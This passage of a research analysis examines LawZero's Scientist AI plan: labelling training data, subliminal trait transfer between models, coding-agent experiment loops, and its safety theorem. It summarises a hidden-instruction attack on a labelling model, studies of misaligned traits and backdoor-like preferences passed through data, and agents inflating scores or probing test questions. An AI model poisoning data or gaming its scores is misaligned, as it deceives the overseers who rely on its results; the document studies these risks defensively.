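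Whether the errors are related also matters. Scattered mistakes may partly cancel out, or the network may treat them as noise. A labeller that records a medical website's confident claims as fact will make the same kind of mistake thousands of times, and the Predictor may learn that the website is reliable because its claims keep matching "facts" that came from it. In the exact theory, no later evidence can correct a false statement recorded as fact, because that statement has probability 1. A real network would be less rigid, but nobody has shown by how much. Bengio's view probably holds if errors are rare within each subject and aren't all biased in the same direction.

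Deciding source by source avoids most of this. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. They argue that a contextualized dataset would be safe, because each copy would teach the Predictor only about the people who say such things. But with the labeller above, a million copies would produce about 5,000 records stating as fact that the Earth is flat. A source rule would produce none, unless the engineers had approved one of the websites carrying the text.

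The source rule misses facts that appear in ordinary text. This does little harm, because those statements stay in the data as communication acts and the Predictor can still estimate whether they are true. A bad decision about a source would corrupt many records at once, but there are few enough sources for people to examine each one.

A source rule also helps against sabotage. A hostile web page could contain hidden instructions for the labeller to mark its contents as fact. When an audience member asked about this kind of poisoning, Bengio said the team must verify that a page comes from where it appears to. He added that separate forms for data and trusted instructions would prevent text on a web page from being treated as instructions. That protects the finished Scientist AI, but the labeller is an ordinary language model and can still be fooled. If separate software applies the factual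 label from a list of approved sources, a fooled labeller can still garble a record but can't label it as fact.

### What a language model can pass on

A model that only rewrites text still chooses words, so it might tone down criticism of the company that made it or leave out passages it was trained to avoid. A careful reader could notice this by comparing the records with the originals. But some traits can pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of them.

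Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told the language model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction did not have this effect.

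They got a more worrying result with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained to write insecure code. This training also made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student model still gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

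Transmission mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. In a simplified version, teacher and student start from the same weights, and giving the teacher its trait changes those weights by a small amount d. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. Training the student to match the teacher, with squared error, moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd, and

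d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the trait, whatever the input, and usually moves a little towards it. This is how a student trained on lists of numbers can acquire a preference for owls. If the two networks start from unrelated weights, the same change d may not have the same effect in both, and the argument no longer applies. The proof covers only a single small step, so the evidence for full training runs comes from the experiments.

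LawZero's small models would start from random weights, so this mechanism shouldn't affect them. The fine-tuning experiment is more at risk. If LawZero fine-tuned an open Qwen model on records written by another version of the same model, the conditions would be close to those in the owl experiment. The team should use an unrelated model to prepare the data, but it may be hard to tell which commercial models are related. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed traits to each other in these experiments, apparently because they started from the same weights, which an outsider couldn't have known from their names.

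*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different words or digits. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that worked across different models and survived even when another model paraphrased every example.

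Selecting existing texts can be enough to influence a model trained on them. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues gave models hidden preferences or personas by training them on selected parts of ordinary datasets, and the effect carried over to models with different designs. This took a deliberate method, as the phantom attack did, so an unrelated labeller protects fairly well against accidents but much less well against a model or person trying to influence the result.

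These findings bear on the theory's condition that nobody has chosen the data to steer what happens once the Predictor is in use. Bengio and colleagues think such selection would be difficult, especially after contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave deliberate attacks out of their analysis. However, the number lists passed on a fondness for owls without anyone designing them to, so accidents seem somewhat more likely when the models are related. Passing on that fondness is still a much smaller effect than steering events in the world.

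If an agentic model skewed the data, the safety proof wouldn't reveal it. The proof measures the danger of a Predictor against the Bayesian posterior for the dataset, and skewed data would skew that posterior too. A Predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still give the answers that the agentic model had skewed the data towards. This is a good reason to let that model decide as little as possible when it prepares the data.

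When a model paraphrases the *Courier* article, the record attributes the model's words to the newspaper. The contextualization rules suggest a more accurate record, which would keep the newspaper's exact words and enter any paraphrase as a separate communication act with the model as the speaker. The Predictor could then learn how reliable the model is, as it does with any other source. This takes more storage and makes the dataset more repetitive, but it prevents a model's interpretation from being mistaken for someone else's statement.

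### Checking machine-prepared data

Ordinary software can convert many records without using a language model. These include program outputs, checked proofs, instrument logs, and forum posts that come with an author and a date. A coding agent can write this software, and a person can then read it and test it on documents with known answers. If a model converted a billion documents one by one instead, nobody could read everything it wrote.

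The same goes for some of the more unusual training data. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a forecast changes the outcome, so that the Predictor learns to treat its own answers as events that have effects. A short program could simulate a market where publishing a price forecast moves the price, and repeat the simulation with many different forecasts. The results would count as factual records because they are program outputs.

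For the text that does need a language model, people should audit a sample of the records marked as facts. In the example above, a random sample of 300 from the whole million would include only about seven marked facts. If auditors instead draw all 300 from the marked facts and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among them is below 1%, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. Each subject needs its own sample because errors can cluster in one field. With ten subjects, auditors would check 3,000 records, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. They should also check a smaller sample of communication acts against the original documents, to catch wrong speakers and missing qualifiers like Roy's "may".

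A second model from another family can also check the labels, with a statement counting as fact only if both models agree. Suppose the second model is as accurate as the first. If their mistakes were independent, the share of marked facts that are wrong would fall from about 20% to about 0.1%. But models trained on much the same internet text probably share many misconceptions. If the second model repeated half of the first one's false labels, about 12% of the marked facts would still be wrong. Disagreements between the models help identify records that a person should check, but agreement is only weak evidence that a statement is true.

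The team can also test how much labelling errors matter by deliberately mislabelling claims in a clean dataset, so that 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the marked facts are wrong, and training a small model on each version. It could first spread the errors at random and then put them all in one subject. If the models' probabilities barely changed, that would support Bengio's confidence about small errors. To test whether the labeller passes on hidden traits, the team could have two copies of it prepare the same documents, tell one copy to love owls, and see whether a model trained on that copy's output comes to prefer owls.

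## Running modelling and calibration experiments with coding agents

Once LawZero has contextualized data, it has to find out which models and training objectives bring a Predictor closest to the Bayesian posterior. Coding agents can run hundreds of small experiments to test this, because a program can automatically score probabilities on questions with known answers. Agents have already built statistical models that match or beat experts' models on several small datasets. But when agents try hundreds of changes, some will score well by chance, and agents have no score to optimize for claims whose truth nobody knows.

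### The experiment loop

In its simplest form, an agent repeats five steps:

1. The agent reads the log of earlier experiments and proposes one change to the model or the training objective. It might add a penalty whenever the probabilities of a claim and its opposite don't add up to 1.
2. It writes the code for the change.
3. It trains a small model with the new code.
4. A separate program, which the agent can run but not read or edit, scores the model on questions with known answers.
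5. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code. It logs the result either way.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a version of this loop for designing neural networks. The agent runs only one experiment at a time, which is slow but makes clear which change produced each result. It must also record its hypothesis and the exact change before submitting the experiment, so it can't invent a reason afterwards.

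The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the idea popular in March 2026 with a system called autoresearch. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Together, the changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The 11% speedup is better evidence than the results on the small model, because the agent hadn't chosen the changes by their effect on the larger model.

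### Why probabilities suit the loop

The loop needs a score that an agent can't improve by making the Predictor less honest. A proper scoring rule has this property: on average, it gives the best score to the true probability. The most common one is the log score. For each question, the Predictor pays −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the answer that turned out to be right, so lower is better. For an event that happens 70% of the time, the average costs are:

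- Saying 0.7: −0.7 ln(0.7) − 0.3 ln(0.3) ≈ 0.611
- Saying 0.9: −0.7 ln(0.9) − 0.3 ln(0.1) ≈ 0.765

Exaggeration adds 0.154 to the average loss per question. In general, if the event has probability q and the Predictor assigns it probability p, the average loss is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q.

Some other reasonable-looking scores fail to reward accurate probabilities. One is the distance between the Predictor's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, where lower is better. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, a prediction of 0.7 would score 0.42 on average, while a prediction of 1 would score only 0.30. An agent that minimized this score would therefore produce a Predictor that assigns probabilities of 0 or 1 even when the outcome is uncertain. The share of correct answers is also unsuitable because it counts 0.7 and 0.9 as the same answer.

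A coding agent's experiment loop can use the log score as its only metric, because it rewards informative predictions as well as calibration. An agent told only to improve calibration could produce a Predictor that is calibrated but uninformative. For example, suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the rest. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, but has an average log score of 0.693, while one who says 90% and 10% on the right days scores 0.325 (lower is better).

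The log score penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving 99.9% to a false claim adds a penalty of 6.9, about as much as 11 calibrated answers of 70% add on average. This fits LawZero's worry about unwarranted confidence, but a few errors in the answer key can then dominate the score. An agent would then favour changes that make the Predictor less confident in answers it had right.

### Agents that build Bayesian models

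The most direct evidence comes from ordinary Bayesian statistics. A statistician writes a short program describing how the data could have arisen, including unknown quantities such as the effect of a drug. Software then draws thousands of values for those quantities from the posterior, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits values in proportion to their posterior probability. First attempts often fit badly, and statisticians spend most of their time finding out why.

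Language models have taken over more of this work within about a year. *LLM-BI* (Huang, 2025) had a language model choose the starting beliefs and the statistical model's structure from a plain description, but only for linear regression. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) gave Claude Code a 56-line instruction file and let it run the whole loop on a laptop, editing models in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics. The agent stopped after three failures in a row or 20 attempts in total.

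In Dürr's main test, the agent received 500 made-up data points, about 6% of them extreme outliers. Its first model, a straight line, had a log score of 2.16. Switching to a curve and an error distribution that tolerates outliers lowered the score to 1.32. By the eleventh revision, the agent had found the wave in the data, the region with extra noise and the approximate share of outliers, and the score was 1.23. The true process would score 1.14, but the agent couldn't have reached that because the test points had no outliers, and it couldn't have learned this from the training data.

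*AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with experts. Its system divides the work between two agents. The Interactor writes and runs code to explore and plot the data, then sends a short report to the Modeler, which writes and fits several different Stan programs. The Interactor then criticizes the results, looking for patterns the fitted models have missed, and the cycle repeats. The data never enter the language model's input, so the system can handle datasets too large for earlier systems.

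Farhang and colleagues tested AgentBayes on five datasets from posteriordb, a public collection that pairs real data with models written by experts. The score estimates how well a model predicts each observation from all the others. It is a total log score with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Expert model | AgentBayes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Schools (gains in test scores) | −30.70 | −30.51 | +0.19 |
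| Dugongs (age and length) | 22.52 | 24.90 | +2.38 |
| Surgical (deaths in 12 hospitals) | −40.29 | −38.49 | +1.80 |
| Peregrine (breeding pairs, 1964–2003) | −142.19 | −148.23 | −6.04 |
| Radon (12,573 measurements) | −17,020.07 | −16,285.98 | +734.09 |

AgentBayes did better on four of the five, but the Eight Schools difference is tiny. Farhang and colleagues also picked the winning model using the same score they report, which slightly favours AgentBayes. Luck can't explain the radon result, which is about 6% more probability for a typical measurement.

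The radon data had two faults that the expert model didn't account for. About 2% of the houses had floor number 9, apparently a code for missing information, and the expert model treated it as a real ninth floor. The data also merged counties that shared a name, such as the Franklin Counties of different states, which affected 28% of the measurements. The Interactor noticed the odd floor code and that uranium levels varied within counties, when they should have been constant. It didn't identify the cause, but the Modeler found a way to separate the false variation from the real signal.

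Discoveries like these seem to explain only part of the radon gain, though Farhang and colleagues credit the gain to them. In their own test, the version without the Interactor missed both faults and still beat the expert by 448 points, about 60% of the full gain. Even so, an agent that notices strange codes in a large dataset would be very useful to LawZero, whose contextualized data will have plenty of them.

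AgentBayes also modelled three scientific datasets: the radon data, the responses of fruit-fly larvae to smells, and the wingbeats of flies. It explained 33%, 74% and 95% of the variation, compared with 17%, 24% and 76% for the better of two systems that search for a single equation. These figures come from the data used to fit the models, so they don't penalize overfitting, which gives more flexible models an advantage. The smell study is a more convincing example of useful work. The original researchers had sorted the responses into types and fitted them in stages, while AgentBayes produced one model for all the types, using the same kind of response curve the researchers had chosen.

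On the *AgentBayes* project page, Farhang and colleagues say the agents take hours to do work that can take an expert days to weeks. The comparison is with typical expert effort, as nobody timed experts on the same datasets. Farhang's team had also not yet released the code, so other labs couldn't check the time saving themselves.

A sampler with a mistake in it may run without errors while drawing from the wrong distribution. Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *AI4BayesCode*, therefore have the agent assemble samplers from tested components and write only the parts specific to the model. They also avoid some standard shortcuts that require the agent to derive a formula, because algebra errors are hard to detect.

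Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models can calculate posteriors themselves. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models all the probabilities they needed. Reasoning models could solve the version that had an exact formula. In the harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but made up its output. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior. A lab should therefore accept a number only from a program that actually ran, and keep the program and its output.

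### How far this is from a Predictor

A model of radon levels covers one kind of measurement, and its author has given every unknown quantity a fixed meaning. The Predictor, by contrast, has to handle any statement in natural language and relate it to everything in the dataset. Even 100 true-or-false statements have about 10^30 possible combinations of truth values. Farhang and colleagues say that AgentBayes cannot handle problems with large sets of hidden discrete quantities, and the Predictor's set would be enormous.

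Success with Stan also depends on people being able to read the result. Dürr points out that a reviewer can inspect an AutoStan model and judge whether an improvement makes statistical sense. Nobody can do that with a neural network's weights. So these systems are good evidence that agents can write probabilistic code, find faults in data and respond sensibly to a proper score, but weak evidence that agents can discover the training objective for Scientist AI.

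Agents could use these skills to build small artificial worlds in which to test candidate objectives. In one such world, a hidden claim has a 20% starting probability. One source, which is right 90% of the time, says the claim is true. Another, which is right 70% of the time, says it is false. If their errors are independent, the posterior is

(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.49

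An agent could generate thousands of these worlds, with up to 20 connected claims each. Each world would have at most about a million combinations of truth values, few enough for a computer to check them all and calculate the exact posterior. LawZero could then turn the worlds into short texts, train small Predictors on them, and see which objective brings the Predictors' outputs closest to that posterior.

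Experiments also need far fewer questions when the exact posterior is known. If the right answer is 0.7 and a Predictor says 0.75, an experiment with only true-or-false outcomes needs about 1,300 such questions before the average increase in loss from the error is twice its standard error. With the exact posterior, one question reveals the error. But the program that calculates the posterior needs its own tests, preferably written by someone who didn't write the Predictor's code. If one agent writes both programs, they could agree because they share a mistake.

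### When the best result is luck

The loop keeps whatever scores best, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too good to be true. Take 200 changes that make no real difference, and score each one on 500 questions. If the difference from the old model varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average difference is

0.2 / √500 ≈ 0.009

The highest of 200 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. So the best of the useless changes will appear to improve the score by about

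2.75 × 0.009 ≈ 0.025

That would look like a success. Six of the eight changes that the agent kept in AutoStan's main run had smaller gains.

Keeping one lucky change after another can be even worse. A useless change has a 50% chance of looking like an improvement, and when it does, the average false gain in this example is about 0.007. Keeping ten useless changes that looked like improvements adds about 0.07 to the apparent progress if their effects are independent.

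Something like this seems to have happened in another of Dürr's tests. The data came from a known process, which scored 1.4039 on the 200 test points. The agent made four small changes, each improving its score by no more than 0.001, and ended with a slightly better score than the true process, 1.4014. No model can beat the true process on average, so the agent had fitted chance patterns in the test set. In a third test, it added a bend to a relationship that was actually linear, and the score improved again. Dürr reports both as mild overfitting.

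But agents don't always overfit. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran Claude agents on eight machine-learning datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents received scores on one set of examples, while the researchers kept another set hidden. Scores on the two sets stayed close for all eight datasets.

The size of their test sets, most of which had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, probably helped. In the calculation above, 5,000 questions would cut the lucky gain from 0.025 to about 0.008, and 50,000 would cut it to 0.0025. Bertran and colleagues offer a further explanation, that good training recipes are short. A short recipe has little room for the quirks of particular test questions. They summarized each recipe in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a fresh agent that had never seen the test scores. At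 38 of 41 points in the search, the fresh agent did about as well as the original or better.

The search can also favour the wrong candidates when each one is scored on a different test. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied agents on 30 past data-science competitions. When the agents chose their own test examples and reported their own scores, their results stopped improving after the first day. Some candidates had drawn easy examples, and bugs in the scoring code gave others perfect marks. Using one hidden test for all candidates raised the agents' average standing among human competitors by 13 percentile points after one day and 18 after three.

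### Keeping luck out of the results

A program outside the agent's control should score every candidate on the same questions. It is also usually worth adding questions. Using four times as many halves the gain due to luck, whereas cutting the number of attempts from 200 to 20 reduces it by only about a third. LawZero can produce more questions with little effort in mathematics and programming, but in other subjects each one may need careful work by a person.

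The loop should also discard very small gains. With 500 questions and a standard error of 0.009, a rule that keeps a change only if it improves the score by 0.02 would reject almost 99% of useless changes on their first test. It would also reject real gains of 0.01, so a lab that wants small improvements needs a larger test.

Agents may not need to see the exact score. Bertran and colleagues repeated their experiments but told the agents only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. The agents did at least as well on all eight datasets. Withholding the exact score also limits how much an agent can learn about individual questions, whether by accident or by the deliberate probing that some agents have tried.

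The final winner should be tested on fresh questions that played no part in the search. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a project to make agent software cheaper to run, froze each candidate before its final test and never passed the result back to the search. Candidates that failed were rejected, with no attempt to repair them, because a final test that leads to another round of changes becomes part of the search. For Scientist AI, the fresh questions should come from a part of the fixed dataset that the team set aside at the start. Using the outcomes of forecasts the Predictor has already published would break consequence invariance.

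LawZero should also set the stopping rule in advance. Dürr's limit of three failures in a row or 20 attempts is crude, but it stops anyone from running the loop until a hoped-for result appears. A researcher who tests the winner on fresh questions after every ten attempts, and stops the first time it passes, gets repeated chances to pass the final test by luck.

Asking a fresh agent to reproduce the result from a short description is a good last check. Bertran and colleagues tested it by giving some agents the test examples and telling them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points in those runs, the visible score was more than 10% better than the hidden one. The fresh agents reproduced none of those 38 results, and also failed to reproduce six of the 64 sound ones. For LawZero, this check would require one extra training run per winner, which takes little compute for a small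 model.

### Benchmarks that drop after any fine-tuning

These precautions rely on the starting model's score being meaningful, which it often isn't. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most open models have probably overfitted the public benchmarks and lose points after any fine-tuning.

Suppose an open model scores 70 on a benchmark, and 6 of those points come from tuning to the test. LawZero fine-tunes it with the new objective, and the score falls to 65. If the fine-tuning also removed those 6 points, the method has raised the model's actual ability by 1 point, from 64 to 65, even though the lower score looks like a loss of 5.

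If a control copy fine-tuned on ordinary text fell to 64, the copy trained with the new objective would be 1 point ahead. But the two copies may not lose the same number of points gained by overfitting, because the contextualized text looks less like the benchmark questions than ordinary text does. LawZero could measure overfitting more directly by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If fine-tuning lowers the score on the old questions but not on the new ones, the model had overfitted the benchmark, whereas a drop on both means it has lost some ability.

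The problem gets worse when an agent runs the comparison. An agent that has to improve honesty without losing benchmark points will tend to choose very light fine-tuning, because that preserves the false points. The resulting model would look safe and capable mainly because it had hardly changed. A lab could prevent this by fixing the amount of training and letting the agent vary only the method.

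The problem remains if LawZero trains small models from scratch but compares them with existing open models, because the open models may already have been trained on tasks like those in the benchmark. For a fair comparison, LawZero would need to train its own ordinary model on the same data as the new one, which roughly doubles the computing needed. The extra computing seems worthwhile in experiments meant to win funding for a larger version.

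### Claims with no answer key

All these scores require known answers, but the Predictor would be most valuable where the answers aren't known. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that there is no ground truth for most of the topics people would want to ask about, such as what people actually want, psychology, history and society. The data on these topics are almost all communication acts.

A program can still hide some of the statements and score how well the Predictor predicts them. But two Predictors could score equally well and still disagree about the world. If nearly every newspaper in a country praises a minister, one Predictor might attribute the praise to the minister's honesty and another to the editors' fear. Both would predict more praise tomorrow and get the same score.

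Bengio answers that the true explanation should also fit everything else in the data. Leaked accounts or reports from exiled journalists might be easy to explain if the editors are afraid and hard otherwise. This is a good argument when the dataset contains such evidence. If it doesn't, no experiment will distinguish the two Predictors, and their answers will depend on their starting beliefs.

Some disputed claims are settled later, when a government opens an archive or a court hears new evidence. LawZero could train a Predictor on text from before the claim was settled and score it on the claim. In the interview, Bengio agreed that fine-tuning would have the model predict past events from earlier data. However, an existing model's training data probably includes the outcome, so a clean test requires a model trained from scratch on older text. Claims that have been settled may also be easier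 than those that remain open.

Another option is to check whether the Predictor's answers are consistent. If it gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, at least one number must be wrong. Filbry and colleagues tested three language models this way with questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent in almost every test. When they asked them in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. The results from separate conversations are more relevant here because the Predictor will often have to answer related questions separately.

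An agent could use these checks to improve a Predictor without needing the correct answers, but consistency is much easier than accuracy. A Predictor would pass if it gave 99% to the Earth being flat and 1% to it not being flat, or if it gave 50% to every claim and its opposite.

This difficulty is more serious for the guardrail. To check an estimate that certain actions have a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, someone would have to watch tens of thousands of them and count the disasters. LawZero can score the guardrail on small, common harms and on simulated ones, but it will have to rely on theory and judgement for the rare disasters it most wants to prevent.

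While agents improve the Predictor's scores, they may also change its answers to questions that aren't scored. A change that makes the Predictor more confident might help in mathematics, where it is usually right, but also make it more confident about politics, where its answers aren't scored. The loop should record how each change affects the Predictor's answers on a fixed list of unscored claims. If a small gain in mathematics comes with large shifts in the answers about politics or harm, a person should review those answers before the agent keeps the change.

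## Using AI on the theory and the proofs

The case for Scientist AI's safety is a mathematical argument, and in 2026 AI models have proved results that experts had failed to prove for decades. Agents could therefore do a lot to check and improve LawZero's theory. But the proof of the theory's main safety theorem is only a few lines long. Most of the difficulty is in the premises, some of which no proof can settle.

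### What the safety theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if answering questions behind its guardrail, rather than withholding every answer, raises the odds of that event by more than the designers allow. These odds come from the exact Bayesian posterior, so the definition excludes dangers that the data don't reveal.

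Dangerous Predictors may be rare among networks with random weights, but so are accurate ones, and training still finds accurate ones because it follows the training error downhill. Bengio and colleagues therefore sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training error, and compare only Predictors in the same band. Their bound uses two numbers:

- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
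- C is the largest factor by which training raises that share in any band.

At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if such Predictors are rare at the start and training doesn't favour them. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. The overall chance is an average across the bands, so it is also at most C × R. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

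But if training always produced a dangerous Predictor, C would be at least a billion and C × R would be at least 1, so the theorem would be true but useless. Its usefulness depends on the sizes of C and R, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge nobody can compute directly in practice.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot and has to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

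0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent, and a single misunderstanding could cause all 10,000. A Predictor that took "harm" to mean only physical injury might approve every message. If one Predictor in 100 had that misunderstanding, R would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare because it would conflict with too much of the other data, and this expectation matters far more than the algebra.

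For C, they rely on consequence invariance. If training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, it can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

### The premises that carry the weight

The theorem formally needs only the limit on C. The wider case for a safe and accurate Predictor depends on several other premises:

- The network has to understand factual statements as people intend them, even in fields where it has seen few established facts.
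- Its probabilities have to converge on the posterior for the questions people actually ask. Once you grant this, the proof that unwarranted confidence becomes rare takes two lines, because every such failure is a sizeable gap between the Predictor's probability and the posterior.
- Training has to be symmetric. If two future outcomes are interchangeable under the starting belief, swapping them everywhere must not change how training proceeds. This is the formal version of consequence invariance, and Bengio and colleagues call it "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior".
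- The guardrail has to be good enough even with perfect probabilities. It checks one answer at a time, and small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects simply added, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold.

If the guardrail failed even with perfect probabilities, the Predictor LawZero is aiming for would be dangerous, and better training would only bring the actual Predictor closer to it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the theory, calls it "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

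### What AI has proved, and how Lean checks it

One of the best examples of AI mathematics is a result in theoretical computer science on the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and after decades of tiny improvements, many researchers assumed nobody could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992. It also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

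Claude discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it came up with the algorithm instead, writing 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, then simplified and strengthened the result. By 14 October, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, had a simpler proof with weaker exponents. A swarm of agents explored possible simplifications, while Karingula and Lovett directed the work and refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex. The core of the proof is an identity that a reader can check by multiplying out a few brackets. LawZero needs this kind of simplification too, because the people who rely on a safety argument have to understand it.

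After Alman and Vassilevska Williams finished writing, an internal Anthropic model certified their main results in Lean. In Lean, someone writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language, and then a person or a model writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects any proof with a gap. Mathlib, a large shared library, supplies standard mathematics that has already passed the same check. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so a lab can accept one from an agent it doesn't trust. David Dalrymple adds in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the kernel is much harder to cheat than software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

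A certificate covers only the theorems that someone has put into Lean. Anthropic's model certified the 3SUM and shortest-route results for whole numbers, but not the versions for real numbers.

People still do much of the work of finding the question. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a February result in particle physics. Physicists chose the problem and worked out small cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified their expressions and guessed a general formula, which another version of the model proved in about 12 hours. The 3SUM algorithm shows that a model can now go well beyond the task it was given. But both problems were stated precisely, and no one has yet done that for the question of whether the network will understand ordinary language.

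### Putting agents to work on LawZero's theory

The obvious first job is to write the definitions in Lean. An agent could probably verify the safety theorem quickly, because its proof never uses the meaning of "dangerous" and would work just as well for Predictors that overestimate rain. Defining "dangerous" is harder, because the definition compares the outcomes of releasing and withholding the system's answers, and the paper's formal language leaves out such interventions. Bengio and colleagues point this out and sketch a repair, which an agent could try to complete.

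Agents could then check each deduction and look for counterexamples. The paper's fallback argument, which drops the limit on C and covers only the end point of training, has a small one. Bengio and colleagues argue that as the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guardrail's decisions approach those of a perfect guardrail. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 1 or more, and some answer raises them by exactly 1. A perfect guardrail withholds it. If the Predictor estimates the increase as 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, its estimates approach the true value, but the guardrail releases the answer every time. Assuming that no answer falls exactly on the threshold fixes the argument. The main theorem is unaffected, but a human reader could easily miss this gap, and Lean would not accept the step.

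There may be a more serious gap in the argument for symmetric training. Bengio and colleagues say training will automatically be symmetric if the training questions cover safety and treat interchangeable outcomes evenly. This might be true for a lookup table that stores a separate number for each question. But training a neural network on one sentence also changes its answers to similarly worded sentences. Swapping two outcomes can change which sentences have similar wording, so balanced questions don't seem to guarantee symmetric training. An agent could test this by training a tiny network, swapping the outcomes, training again and comparing the results.

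Agents could also look for weaker assumptions that still give a useful bound. For example, the main theorem multiplies the worst C by the worst R, even if they come from different bands. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 is dangerous in one band, and training does not change that share. In another band, the share is one in a billion, and training multiplies it by 1,000. Then C × R = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is useless, but multiplying C by R within each band gives a limit of one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues work out a band-by-band version in an appendix. They also say they may want to relax the symmetry requirement, so an agent could try to prove that slightly asymmetric training raises C only slightly.

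Some premises have to be tested by experiment. To test whether R is small, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks independently, grouping them by training error, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would prove much less. If a team examined 3,000 networks from one group and correctly judged all of them safe, it could be 95% confident that the dangerous share of that group was below 0.1%. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would require about three billion networks.

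R is also hard to measure because it concerns networks before training. Almost all of these have a high training error, so random sampling reveals almost nothing about the low-error bands where a good Predictor would end up. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics, and adding noise to training so that it moves among networks with similar errors. For C, they propose checking whether any information available to the training process, such as the gradients it uses to adjust the weights, predicts which networks in a band are dangerous. If so, training could favour those networks by accident.

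Coding agents could run these tests with little compute in small artificial worlds that have exact posteriors, so a program could calculate which Predictors are dangerous. They could also write the language tests that Bengio and colleagues suggest, which include asking about the same claim as a fact and as something somebody said, translating it, and contradicting it. A Predictor that understands factual statements should change its answer only when the meaning changes.

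### Premises that no proof can check

The 3SUM result also shows that a correct proof can rest on a false premise. For decades, researchers proved that if 3SUM is hard, then various other problems must be hard too. Those proofs are still correct, but the premise that 3SUM is hard was false.

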